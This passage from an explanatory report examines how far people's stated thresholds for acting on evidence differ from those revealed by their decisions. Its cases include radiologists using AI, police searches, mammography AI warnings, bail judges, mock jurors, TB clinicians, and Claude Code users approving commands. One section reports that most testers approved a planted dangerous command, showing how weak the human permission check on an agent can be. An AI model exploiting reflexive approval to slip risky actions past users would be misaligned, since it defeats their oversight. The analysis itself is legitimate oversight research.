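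The conversion also assumes that the two bell curves have the same width. Researchers can check this only if they have more than one pair of rates for each reviewer. Confidence ratings provide the extra pairs, since each level of confidence acts as a separate criterion.

### Radiologists with and without an AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, collected all the data the logistic method needs from people who were looking at an AI's output. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked with the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history added, with predictions from an AI called CheXpert added, and with both the history and the predictions. In all four conditions, the radiologist used a slider to rate the probability of each abnormality, and gave a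 yes-or-no recommendation on treatment or follow-up for each one they hadn't ruled out.

Agarwal and colleagues used these pairs of answers to estimate how bad each radiologist considered a false positive relative to a miss. Their regression has the same form as the one above, but with the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), in place of p. For the two main abnormalities, the median radiologist treated a false positive as half as bad as a miss, which gives a revealed threshold of 33% by the threshold formula. On the slider, 33% lies in a band labelled "unlikely", so the typical radiologist recommended follow-up for some abnormalities that they had marked as unlikely. This makes sense if a follow-up does much less harm than a missed diagnosis.

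An earlier version of the paper with 180 radiologists (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports how widely the cost ratios varied. The table converts those ratios into thresholds.

| Abnormalities | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two main ones with AI predictions | 21% | 33% | 56% |
| All those with AI predictions | 27% | 46% | 70% |
| All abnormalities | 40% | 60% | 80% |
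| Whether the patient is abnormal at all | 35% | 50% | 72% |

The medians are safer to use here than the averages. For the two main abnormalities, radiologists on average treated a false positive as 1.2 times as bad as a miss, which implies a threshold of 55%. In the main text of the same version, however, a miss is three times as bad as a false positive on average, which implies a threshold of 25%. Both averages can be correct, because a few extreme radiologists dominate an average of ratios, and which ones dominate depends on which error is the numerator. The median doesn't have this problem.

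None of these figures shows whether the AI changed any radiologist's threshold. The 2023 version assumes that each radiologist weighs errors the same way with and without AI, and neither version reports separate thresholds. The data would allow a test, because 33 of the radiologists, all staff of a Vietnamese hospital group, assessed the same 60 patients in all four situations, at least two weeks apart.

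Patel, in *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, reanalysed 40,285 recommendations from the experiment and found that radiologists with AI predictions were more likely to recommend treatment or follow-up than those with only the clinical history. This could happen because the radiologists lowered their threshold or because they rated abnormalities as more probable. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI's predicted probability of an abnormality was between 20% and 60%, seeing the prediction raised the radiologists' own probability ratings. An analyst would have to compare recommendations at the same rated probability, with and without AI, before concluding that the threshold had changed.

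The group averages show why both numbers are needed. The 33 hospital radiologists gave an average probability of 25% and recommended action in 40% of cases. Another 35 radiologists, from teleradiology companies that read X-rays remotely for hospitals, gave an average of 24% but recommended action in only 23% of cases. The hospital group probably had lower thresholds, although groups with the same average can still differ in how many of their ratings lie between 20% and 50%.

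The radiologists' recommendations had no consequences for the patients, whose treatment was long over. Some radiologists could earn a bonus for accurate probabilities, but none could earn one for good recommendations. Radiologists also don't normally make the treatment decision, so they had to answer as if they were the treating physician. Their thresholds may therefore differ from those they would use in a clinic. The papers report no stated thresholds to compare them with.

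### Errors in the ratings

The logistic method treats each rating as the exact probability on which the person acted. If a reviewer's ratings instead scatter randomly around what she believes, the fitted curve becomes shallower and its midpoint also moves. The midpoint moves because error has disproportionately raised the highest ratings and lowered the lowest ones, so the belief behind an extreme rating is usually closer to the average than the rating is.

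Let μ be the average rating and λ the reliability of the ratings, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences in belief. If beliefs and errors both follow bell curves, the estimated threshold is

estimate = μ + (t − μ) / λ.

Since λ is less than 1, error pushes the estimate away from the average case. The table uses an average rating of 30% and a reliability of 0.75.

| True threshold | Estimated threshold |
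|---|---|
| 15% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 45% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% |

A careful reviewer with a low threshold will look more cautious than she is, and a strict one will look stricter than she is. This can make a threshold gap appear where none exists. If the reviewers in the table all stated their true thresholds, the first would still appear to have a gap of minus 5 points and the last a gap of plus 10.

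In the radiology experiment, the median threshold (33%) was above the average rating (23%), so random error in the ratings would have pushed the threshold estimate up. The true median is probably somewhat lower, though perhaps not by much, because the radiologists gave the rating and the recommendation in the same sitting.

Correcting the estimate requires knowing λ. Measuring λ by having people rate the same case twice makes it look too low and leads to an overcorrection, because only error that affects the rating but not the decision shifts the estimated threshold. A radiologist who gives an X-ray 20% in March and 40% in April may have seen it differently the second time. If she also recommended follow-up only in April, her rating and decision changed together, and there is nothing to correct.

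When Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave the AI, they used other radiologists' ratings of the same case to correct for the difference between two readings of an X-ray. This correction lowered the estimated weight from 0.49 to 0.29, where 1 would be the right weight. Their regression for the cost ratios uses the radiologists' uncorrected ratings.

Boland and Lehmann's method is less affected by random error. If a doctor's beliefs scatter evenly around the calculator's figure, she is still equally likely to treat or not when that figure equals her threshold. The scatter flattens her curve without moving its midpoint. A consistent difference between her beliefs and the calculator's figures does move the midpoint, as with the doctor who doubles every risk.

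Ratings can also be wrong because people adjust them to fit decisions they have already made. A reviewer who has just suspended a user may be reluctant to record that the problem was only 20% likely. Suppose she acts at 15%, then adds 20 points to her rating whenever she has acted and subtracts 10, stopping at zero, whenever she has dismissed. None of her ratings now lies between 5% and 35%, so any threshold in that range fits her decisions. A researcher who picks the middle will report 20%. She will also look perfectly consistent, because the adjustment has removed the borderline ratings that would have shown any wavering.

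Asking for the rating first prevents this adjustment, but it may change the decision. Simon and Mahan's participants convicted less often when they had estimated a probability beforehand, though their groups were small. Warning signs of the adjustment include a gap in the middle of a reviewer's ratings and a difference between her ratings and those of a colleague who saw the same cases without having to decide them.

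### What a misplaced threshold costs

A reviewer whose revealed threshold is well away from the optimum may still do little harm, because a misplaced threshold changes only the decisions on cases between the two. Take a reviewer who dismisses a case of probability p although p is above the optimal threshold t*. Her expected loss, compared with acting, is

p × C_FN − (1 − p) × C_FP = (C_FP + C_FN) × (p − t*).

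The expected loss from dismissing a case is close to zero just above t*, since acting and dismissing are almost equally good there. As the reviewer's threshold rises, she dismisses more cases, and each additional one adds more loss than the last. If cases are spread evenly, the total loss therefore grows with the square of the distance between her threshold and t*.

Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive, so the best threshold is 10%, and 1,000 cases have probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Even the best threshold then produces errors that are together as bad as 450 false positives.

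| Threshold used | Total cost, in false positives | Increase over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 450 | – |
| 15% | 463 | 3% |
| 20% | 500 | 11% |
| 30% | 650 | 44% |
| 40% | 900 | 100% |

A reviewer who states a threshold of 10% and acts at 15% needs little correction, whereas the reviewer from the start of this section, who acts at 40%, doubles the cost.

The extra loss from dismissing cases with probabilities between 10% and 40% depends on how many of them are in the queue. In this example, 300 of the 1,000 cases are in that range, and dismissing them means missing 75 real problems to avoid 225 false positives. If only 20 cases were in that range, with the same average probability of 25%, she would miss 5 real problems to avoid 15 false positives. The extra loss would be 30 instead of 450.

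The gap in percentage points between a reviewer's threshold and the optimal one is a poor measure of harm when the optimum is very low. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the optimum is 1%. In a queue with evenly spread probabilities, a reviewer who acts only at 6% or above raises the total harm by 25%. The same five-point gap raises it by only 3% when the optimum is 10% and the reviewer's threshold is 15%. A real queue of AI flags may well have far more cases between 1% and 6% than an even spread would, which would increase the harm further.

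A small error in the threshold does more harm when many cases fall near it, but a researcher can then estimate the reviewer's threshold from a few dozen to a few hundred decisions. When borderline cases are scarce, the threshold is harder to estimate, though a small error does little damage unless a miss is catastrophic.

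## Inferring the threshold from the outcomes of reviewed cases

Few organisations ask reviewers to rate how probable a problem is before they decide. Many record the decision, and sometimes it later becomes clear whether there was a problem, as when a search turns up drugs or a biopsy finds cancer. Researchers can use these outcomes in place of the missing ratings, but outcomes are often known for only one of the two possible decisions, and they reflect a reviewer's skill as well as their threshold. This section covers studies of police officers, radiologists, judges and programmers. The radiologists who read mammograms, the judges and the programmers were all responding to an automated system, though only the mammography warnings closely resemble AI flags.

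### Averages and marginal cases

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test as a way to detect discrimination in lending. If a bank holds two groups to the same standard, he argued, borrowers from both groups should repay equally often. A higher repayment rate in one group suggests that the bank lent only to its safest applicants. According to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), this has become one of the most popular ways to look for discrimination. For reviewers, the equivalent of the repayment rate is the share of acted-on cases in which the problem is real, called the success rate below. (Police researchers call it the hit rate, which means something else in signal detection theory.)

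Suppose a reviewer acts on every case above 20%. One of her queues holds equal numbers of cases at 25% and 90%, and the other holds equal numbers at 25% and 30%. She acts on all of them, so her success rate is 57.5% in the first queue and 27.5% in the second. Someone using the outcome test would conclude that she is much stricter in the first queue, although she uses the same threshold in both. Becker's argument is about marginal cases, which lie at the threshold, but the success rate averages over all the cases she acts on, including those at 90%. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. If she had correctly stated her threshold as 20%, a researcher who took 57.5% as her revealed threshold would also report a threshold gap of 37.5 points that doesn't exist.

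A reviewer's success rate limits where her threshold can be. If she acts only on cases above her threshold, the average probability of those cases can't be below it, so her threshold can't be higher than her success rate. Similarly, it can't be lower than the share of real problems among the cases she dismisses. A reviewer who states a threshold of 50% but has a success rate of 20% either acts on weaker evidence than she says or overestimates how probable the problems are. If her success rate is 70%, her revealed threshold could be on either side of 50%. Both limits are approximate for a reviewer who applies her threshold inconsistently, because she also acts on some cases below it.

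The outcomes of reviewed cases don't determine a reviewer's threshold, even when we also know how often the reviewer acts. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, construct an example in which police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue ones, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures fit a threshold of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue ones, which would be bias against red drivers. They fit equally well with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue ones, which would be bias against blue drivers, as long as the blue drivers' probabilities of carrying contraband are more spread out.

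The average success rate can equal the threshold if the people under scrutiny adapt. Simoiu and colleagues describe a 2001 model by Knowles and colleagues in which this happens because drivers weigh the benefit of carrying contraband against the risk of a search. Critics object that every driver would have to know their own chance of being searched. Spammers who test a filter thousands of times may come close to knowing their chance of being flagged, but a person who confides a violent plan to a chatbot probably doesn't know theirs.

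### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues' own solution, the threshold test, estimates the thresholds and the spread of probabilities together. It assumes that every traffic stop goes as follows:

1. The officer sees evidence that gives a probability p that the driver has contraband. The average and spread of p depend on the driver's race and the police department.
2. The officer searches if p is at least t, the department's threshold for drivers of that race.
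3. The search finds contraband with probability p.

For each race in each department, the data provide two numbers (the search rate and the success rate), but the model has three unknowns (the average of p, its spread and the threshold). Simoiu and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that the average and the spread each combine one effect of race with one effect of department. With 100 departments and four racial groups, this leaves 606 unknowns to estimate from 800 observed rates. They also assume that departments resemble each other to some degree, which makes the estimates for departments with few stops more stable.

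They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Driver's race | Stops with a search | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The estimated threshold for Black drivers is less than half that for white drivers, even though searches of the two groups succeeded almost equally often. The estimated threshold for Asian drivers is nearly twice that for Black drivers, although searches of Asian drivers succeeded less often.

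In Raleigh, the outcome test and the threshold test give opposite results. Searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which by the outcome test means bias against white drivers. But the threshold test estimates a lower search threshold for Black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%), which means bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that more of the stopped Black drivers had contraband in plain view. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to end in a search because the officer saw suspected contraband, and such searches succeed 52% of the time. These easy cases would raise the average success rate for Black drivers, just as the 90% cases raise the average in the reviewer's queue. The researchers say it is hard to know for sure which test describes Raleigh better.

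The differences between groups remained when Simoiu and colleagues simulated officers whose thresholds varied randomly from stop to stop. The test also found little "discrimination" when they replaced race with the day of the week or the season, as it should. But the levels of the thresholds are much less certain. When the researchers counted only searches that officers had justified by probable cause, and left out those that a driver's probation status had probably prompted, the estimates rose to 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian, 21% for Hispanic and 8% for Black drivers. The original data also included searches made for other reasons, such as after an arrest, which officers often carry out as a matter of policy whatever the evidence.

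This matters less for studying discrimination, since Black and Hispanic drivers still faced lower thresholds than white drivers, but it is a serious problem for measuring a threshold gap. For white drivers, an officer who states a threshold of 30% would have a gap of minus 15 points by one estimate and plus 10 by the other. As with fitted curves, an analyst would need to treat suspensions and police referrals separately.

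Like Boland and Lehmann's method, the threshold test also makes officers who overestimate how often Black drivers carry contraband appear to have a lower threshold for searching them. The data did not record which crime an officer suspected, and an officer might reasonably search on weaker evidence for a gun than for marijuana.

*Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) applies the method to medicine, where the success rate is the share of tests that come back positive. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) presents a version that runs more than a hundred times faster. Using the test properly also takes considerable statistical knowledge, according to *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018).

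A large platform could in principle treat its review teams as the departments and its types of flag as the groups. But someone other than the reviewer would have to determine whether each flag was right, because if the reviewer's confirmation counts as proof, every action counts as a success by definition.

### The missing outcomes of dismissed flags

An officer learns whether a driver had contraband only by searching, whereas a judge learns whether a defendant will come back to court only by releasing them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, call this the selective labels problem. With AI flags, outcomes can be missing whether the reviewer acts on the flag or dismisses it. A ban may hide what the user would have done next, and a dismissed threat comes to light only if the person carries it out and somebody connects it to the flag.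 Random audits of dismissed flags would recover some of the missing outcomes.

In the German mammography study PRAIM, radiologists first read each mammogram without the AI's marks. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a warning showed the suspicious region, and the radiologist accepted or rejected the warning. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists saw a warning for 2,233 examinations and accepted it for 1,077, or 48%. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls for further tests, which found 204 cancers.

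About 38% of these recalls found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group. By the outcome test, radiologists were stricter about recalling a woman after a warning than they usually were. They may have been, but the rate could also be higher because some of the cancers were obvious once the AI had pointed to them.

The success rate for accepting a warning is 204 out of 1,077, or 19%, so the radiologists' average threshold for accepting one is at most about 19%. This upper limit would be somewhat higher if any of the 536 women who were not recalled after their warnings were accepted also had cancer.

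The floor depends on whether the radiologists were right to reject 1,156 warnings. Eisemann and colleagues say that nobody knows, and they leave the question to an analysis after two to three years of follow-up. If 1% of the women with rejected warnings had cancer, the radiologists rejected warnings for about 12 cancers, and their typical threshold lies between 1% and 19%. If 10% did, they rejected warnings for about 116 cancers, more than half as many as were found through accepted warnings, and the threshold lies between 10% and 19%. An acceptance rate of 48% is compatible with both. A woman whose warning was rejected could also still be recalled, because a second radiologist read each examination and could send it to the conference that decided on recalls.

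Some missed cancers appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two rounds of screening. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women under AI-supported screening and 1.76 under standard double reading. These rates are useful for choosing between screening methods, but to learn about thresholds, researchers would have to link each interval cancer to an AI flag that a radiologist had rejected.

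### Flags from an AI and flags from a colleague

In ScreenTrustCAD, another mammography study, two radiologists and an AI independently read each of 54,991 examinations. If any of the three flagged an examination, it went to a consensus discussion, in which radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. Lunit, which sells mammography AI, gives on its website the figures for flags from a single reader. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives them for all combinations of readers.

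| Who flagged the examination | Women recalled | Recalls that found cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

When only the AI had flagged an examination, the radiologists recalled the woman about a third as often as when only a colleague had, and the recalls found cancer more than six times as often. The radiologists may well have demanded far more evidence when the flag came from the AI, but a single threshold could produce the same figures. This would happen if most AI-only flags were obvious false alarms and a few were striking cancers, while nearly all the colleagues' flags were doubtful. The radiologists would then recall a smaller share of the women flagged only by the AI, but find cancer in a larger share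 of those they recalled.

For women flagged by one radiologist, the threshold for a recall was at most 3.4%. Proving a double standard would require showing that the threshold for AI-only flags was higher. The floor for that threshold is the share of cancers among the 1,800 women whom only the AI flagged and the radiologists didn't recall. At least 62 of these women would need to have had cancer to put the floor above 3.4%, and a smaller number would leave the question open. By comparison, 19 cancers were found in the 86 recalls after AI-only flags. AuntMinnie reports that the researchers planned to analyse interval cancers once enough time had passed.

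These averages also don't establish that the radiologists should have recalled more women flagged only by the AI and fewer flagged only by radiologists. That might be right, since even flags from both radiologists rarely led to a cancer when the AI disagreed. But the next AI-only flag they would have recalled may have been much less likely to lead to a cancer than the 86 they chose.

### Judges and a risk score

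Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid some of these problems by randomising whether a judge sees an algorithm's recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether an arrested person must deposit cash to be released. In a random half of cases, the researchers showed the judge a recommendation from a risk score based on age and criminal history. Their analysis covers interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

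A false positive here means demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well without paying it. Nobody can count these people directly, but because of the randomisation, about the same share of people in each half would have behaved well if released without paying. If a judge who sees the score releases five more of these people per hundred cases, the judge must wrongly demand cash from five fewer. The researchers can therefore calculate how the score changes the number of false positives without knowing the total number of false positives in either half. They found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions.

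The score never decided a case alone, so comparing it with the judge gives only a range. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested whether that range favoured the judge or the score at every error-cost ratio from 0.01 to 100. For failure to appear in court, the judge did better if a false positive is at least 1.63 times as bad as a miss. For new violent crime, the judge did better if it is at least 0.35 times as bad. By the threshold formula, these ratios correspond to optimal thresholds of 62% and 26%. At lower ratios the results were inconclusive, and the score did not clearly do better at any ratio. The score was harsher overall, recommending cash bail in 37% of the cases where the judge couldn't see it, while the judge demanded cash in 25%.

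This leaves out an important range of opinion. Someone who thinks that missing a violent crime is ten times as bad as demanding cash unnecessarily has an optimal threshold of 9%, and the study can't show whether that person should prefer the judge or the score. The results also don't reveal the judge's own threshold, since they only show which decisions are better under a given view of the costs.

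The researchers define a correct decision by what a person would do if released without paying. They therefore count demanding cash bail as correct even for a person who would miss court with or without it. Bans raise a similar issue when the banned user can open another account.

### Separating skill from threshold

Reviewers who receive similar cases can also have different outcomes because some see the evidence more clearly. The table compares two hypothetical reviewers who both use a 10% threshold in a queue where 10% of cases are real.

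| Sensitivity (d') | Cases acted on | Real problems missed | Acted-on cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 16% | 37% |
| 1 | 35% | 31% | 20% |

The less skilled reviewer acts more often and succeeds less often, so a manager looking only at those two figures would think that this reviewer needs less evidence to act. The manager can distinguish lower skill from a lower threshold by checking how many real problems each reviewer missed. If two reviewers are equally skilled and get similar cases, the one who acts more often should miss fewer. A reviewer who acts more often on similar cases and also misses more must be less skilled.

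Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, used this reasoning to study radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays in the US veterans' health system. The radiologists received patients more or less at random, so each saw a similar mix. The researchers counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one soon afterwards. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more of it, which differences in threshold alone can't explain.

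In the researchers' model, skill accounts for 39% of the variation in diagnoses. The model also suggests that radiologists consider a miss worse than a false positive, so it makes sense for the less skilled ones to diagnose pneumonia on weaker signs. Telling them to diagnose less often would reduce their false positives but make them miss even more cases. In the model, improving skill works better than giving every radiologist the same guideline.

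An organisation that reviews AI flags could make the same comparison if it assigned flags to reviewers at random and later found out about enough of the real problems they had dismissed. Without knowing about these misses, it can't tell a lenient reviewer from one who has trouble distinguishing real problems from false alarms.

### What an approval rate leaves open

An organisation often knows only how frequently people act on flags. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. If each request counts as a flag, the user acts on it by rejecting the command and dismisses it by approving the command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. The company published these figures while introducing an automated check to replace most of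 the requests.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex, though it acknowledges that most commands are probably safe. The rate alone is weak evidence of reflexive approval and almost no evidence about thresholds, since all four hypothetical users in the table reject 3% of commands.

| Commands that are dangerous | User's d' | Threshold for rejecting | Dangerous commands rejected |
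|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.3% | 87% |
| 1% | 3 | 4.5% | 84% |
| 1% | 1 | 4% | 18% |
| 10% | 3 | 98% | 30% |

One of these users rejects a command at the slightest suspicion, and another approves commands that are probably dangerous. Two have nearly the same threshold, but one catches more than four times as many dangerous commands as the other. Even when the base rate in one setting is known, a threshold inferred there may not hold in another. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports that radiologists flagged 34% of a set of mammograms in ordinary screening and 59% of the same set in a study where half showed cancer.

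Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which Anthropic offers as evidence that they examine plans more closely. They probably do, but people can also reject a safe plan because they would rather build something else. The difference between 39% and 3% therefore doesn't show that users need less evidence of danger to reject a plan than to reject a command.

In a more informative experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

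These figures show that the testers missed most of the dangerous commands, but they don't give a threshold, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. Suppose they rejected 3% of the harmless commands and expected one command in a hundred to be dangerous. Their d' would then be about 0.8 and their threshold about 3%. That would mean that people who approved 86% of the dangerous commands were willing to reject a command on a slight suspicion. More likely, many of them didn't read the command, so they never formed a probability to compare with a threshold.

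## How far stated and revealed thresholds differ in the same people

To measure the gap between a person's stated and revealed thresholds, researchers need to know the probability at which she says she would act, how probable she thinks the problem is in a particular case, and what she then decides. Few researchers collect all three. The most useful results come from mock jurors, who tended to convict on weaker evidence than they had said the law requires. Studies of physicians come close to measuring the gap, and research on how people weigh evidence addresses a related question.

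### Jurors who stated a standard and then gave a verdict

Park, Seong and colleagues (2016), in *Juror adjustments to the reasonable doubt standard of proof*, gave a trial scenario to 260 people eligible for jury service. The participants first expressed "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability. They then judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty, chose a verdict and rated their confidence in it. Those who convicted applied a lower standard than they had stated, and the drop was largest among people whose stated standard was very strict.

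Selection would produce some of this even if jurors on average applied the threshold they stated. A juror who states 90%, rates guilt at 75% and convicts must have applied a threshold of 75% or less. If she acquits instead, her threshold could be the 90% she stated, but it could also be 80% or 99%. A conviction can therefore show only that a juror applied a lower threshold than she stated, and an acquittal only that she applied a higher one.

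Suppose 200 jurors all state a threshold of 80%, but at the verdict half apply 70% and half apply 90%, so the average is still 80%. If the ratings of guilt in each half are spread evenly between 60% and 100%, 75 of the more lenient jurors and 25 of the stricter ones convict. The jurors who convict applied an average threshold of 75%, five points below what they stated, while those who acquit applied an average of 85%.

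The link with strictness could come from regression to the mean. Answers to a question about reasonable doubt are partly noise, so someone who gives an extreme answer probably has a less extreme threshold. If stated and applied thresholds both average 80%, vary equally and correlate at 0.5, jurors who state 95% will apply 87.5% on average, and jurors who state 65% will apply 72.5%, even though the average for all jurors is the same on both measures.

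Neither effect can lower the average across all jurors, including those who acquit. Han (2022) reports such an average in *평결범주와 일반인의 법적 판단*, a Korean paper on verdict categories and lay judgement. Han asked 240 adults online for the lowest probability of guilt that allows a conviction beyond reasonable doubt. They then read a weaker or stronger version of a murder case, gave a verdict and rated how likely the defendant was to have committed the murder. Among the 137 people whose answers Han kept, the stated threshold averaged 78%, while Han's estimate of the threshold they applied averaged 61%.

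The 61% figure comes from an odd method. Han fitted a single curve to all participants' ratings and verdicts, then set each person's threshold at the rating where the curve's chance of conviction matched that person's view of how likely anyone charged with a crime is to be guilty. A participant who presumed that most defendants are guilty therefore received a higher threshold than one who didn't, which seems backwards.

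Another regression in the same paper allows a more standard calculation. It predicts the verdict from a person's rating of guilt, r, and their stated threshold, s, both in per cent:

log(chance of convicting / chance of acquitting) = −1.094 + 0.196 × (r − 54) − 0.047 × (s − 78)

Here 54 and 78 are the sample averages. Setting the left-hand side to zero gives

revealed threshold = 59.6 + 0.24 × (s − 78).

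| Stated threshold | Revealed threshold | Threshold gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | −5 |
| 78% (the average) | 60% | −18 |
| 95% | 64% | −31 |

By the threshold formula, the average participant's stated threshold implies that convicting an innocent person is 3.5 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, but their verdicts imply that it is 1.5 times as bad.

Each extra point of stated strictness raised the revealed threshold by only about a quarter of a point. The margin of error is wide, roughly 0.05 to 0.43, but it excludes 1, the slope expected if people applied the thresholds they stated. Park and colleagues found the same pattern, with the largest drop among the strictest people. Regression to the mean could account for much of the shallow slope, but not for the average gap of 18 points between stated and revealed thresholds.

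The choice of participants might account for part of the average. Han excluded 103 of the 240 people as careless because their stated threshold was lower than other percentages they had given, such as the chance that a charged person is guilty. The rule is defensible, since someone who answers like that would logically convict before hearing any evidence, but it removes people with low stated thresholds and hardly anyone with high ones. If the excluded people had stated 50% on average, the mean for all 240 would be 66% and the gap would shrink to about 9 points, assuming their verdicts followed the same pattern. The gap would disappear entirely if their stated thresholds had averaged about 22%.

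The wording of the questions is also a problem, because participants were not asked what they would personally require. Han asked what a verdict beyond reasonable doubt requires, and Park and colleagues asked participants to interpret the legal standard. A juror might believe that the law demands 90%, think this too strict and convict at 70%. She would be departing from the legal threshold as she understands it, but if asked for her own threshold, she might also say 70%.

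Stated thresholds also predict individual verdicts rather poorly. The simplest prediction is that a juror convicts if her rating of guilt exceeds her stated threshold. According to Han's review of earlier work, this rule matched 73% to 88% of verdicts in a 1985 study by Dane, depending on how he elicited the threshold, and about 60% to 63% in Dhami's comparison of elicitation methods. In Han's own 2021 experiments, it matched 71% of verdicts for students and 62% for other adults. For comparison, always predicting acquittal would have been correct for about 61% of the 2022 participants.

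### Jurors who never stated one

Teitcher estimated revealed thresholds for 399 American mock jurors in two experiments. The jurors read a 900-word summary of a case against a man accused of taking $5,200 from his company's safe. An eyewitness was confident that he did it, and an alibi witness had seen him far away shortly afterwards. In the version some jurors read, a security guard had also died and the charges included manslaughter. All the jurors read official instructions on the standard of proof before and after the case. In the second experiment, some also learned what sentence would follow a conviction.

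| Experiment and charge | Sentence disclosed | Revealed threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, theft | None | 69% | 59–78% |
| 1, theft and manslaughter | None | 75% | 67–80% |
| 2, theft | None | 59% | 36–74% |
| 2, theft | 2–6 years | 76% | 70–85% |
| 2, theft | 7–20 years | 80% | 73–86% |
| 2, theft and manslaughter | None | 70% | 60–79% |
| 2, theft and manslaughter | 2–6 years | 77% | 69–83% |
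| 2, theft and manslaughter | 7–20 years | 76% | 69–83% |

Teitcher did not ask these jurors for a threshold, so any gap has to be measured against a figure from other people. Dhami and colleagues, like many others, take "beyond a reasonable doubt" to mean 90%. All eight intervals lie below 90%, and the gaps run from minus 10 to minus 31 points. The jurors in Simon and Mahan's 1971 study stated 79% on average. Six of the eight intervals include that figure, and the gaps measured against it run from minus 20 points to plus 1.

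Teitcher concludes that neither the charge nor the sentence affected the threshold, because the intervals overlap. The conclusion about the charge fits earlier research. Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson (2018) report that most studies found that the seriousness of an offence either had no effect on jurors or made them more willing to acquit. But requiring intervals not to overlap is too strict a test for the effect of the sentence. Among jurors who heard only the theft charge, the threshold was 21 points higher with a disclosed sentence of 7 to 20 years than with none, with a standard error of about 9 points for the difference. This difference would be significant on its own, but it is less convincing as one of many possible comparisons. If the effect is real, the threshold a juror states before learning the sentence may not be the right one to compare with her later verdict.

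Magnussen, Eilertsen and colleagues (2013), in *The Probability of Guilt in Criminal Cases*, found revealed thresholds at the low end of Teitcher's range. They showed video-recorded witness statements to young and elderly laypeople and to police officers. Most were willing to convict once they judged guilt more than 60% probable. These participants had no jury instructions, so they may not have thought they were applying a 90% standard. When the researchers let people deliberate as a jury, the threshold rose towards the one trial judges used under the same conditions.

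### Physicians

de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review studies that asked clinicians how probable tuberculosis must be before they treat it. Doctors often face this decision without a definite test result, since some patients can't produce a sample and microscopy misses many cases. In two of the studies, researchers also calculated a threshold from the clinicians' own estimates of the harms of the disease and of the drugs, and another from estimates in the medical literature.

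| Type of threshold | 28 professionals in Rwanda | 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 52.5% | 25% |
| Calculated from their own estimates | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| The same, with cost and regret included | 11.9% | 2.0% |
| Calculated from the literature | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The Rwandan clinicians' answers imply a threshold of 52.5%, which means that treating a healthy person is slightly worse than leaving a sick one untreated, but also a threshold of 2.8%, which means that leaving the sick person untreated is about 35 times as bad. Since the clinicians' own estimates of the harms lead to nearly the same threshold as the literature, de Rooij and colleagues infer that clinicians know the harms reasonably well, and that the discrepancy arises when they combine the harms into a single number. Regret over harming a patient with unnecessary drugs may explain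 part of the discrepancy in Rwanda, where including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold to 11.9%. Including them didn't raise the threshold in the South Asian study.

This is a difference between two ways of stating a threshold, as with the juror who wants to be 90% sure but rates both errors as equally bad. It is not a threshold gap, because neither row comes from decisions about patients.

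Boyles and colleagues studied revealed thresholds for tuberculosis by having clinicians in South Africa decide what to do for hypothetical patients with HIV, whose probability of tuberculosis varied at random. De Rooij and colleagues also describe this study.

| Patient | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital, possible tuberculosis outside the brain | 79.6% | 3.4% |
| Outpatient, possible tuberculosis of the lungs | 74.5% | 29.1% |
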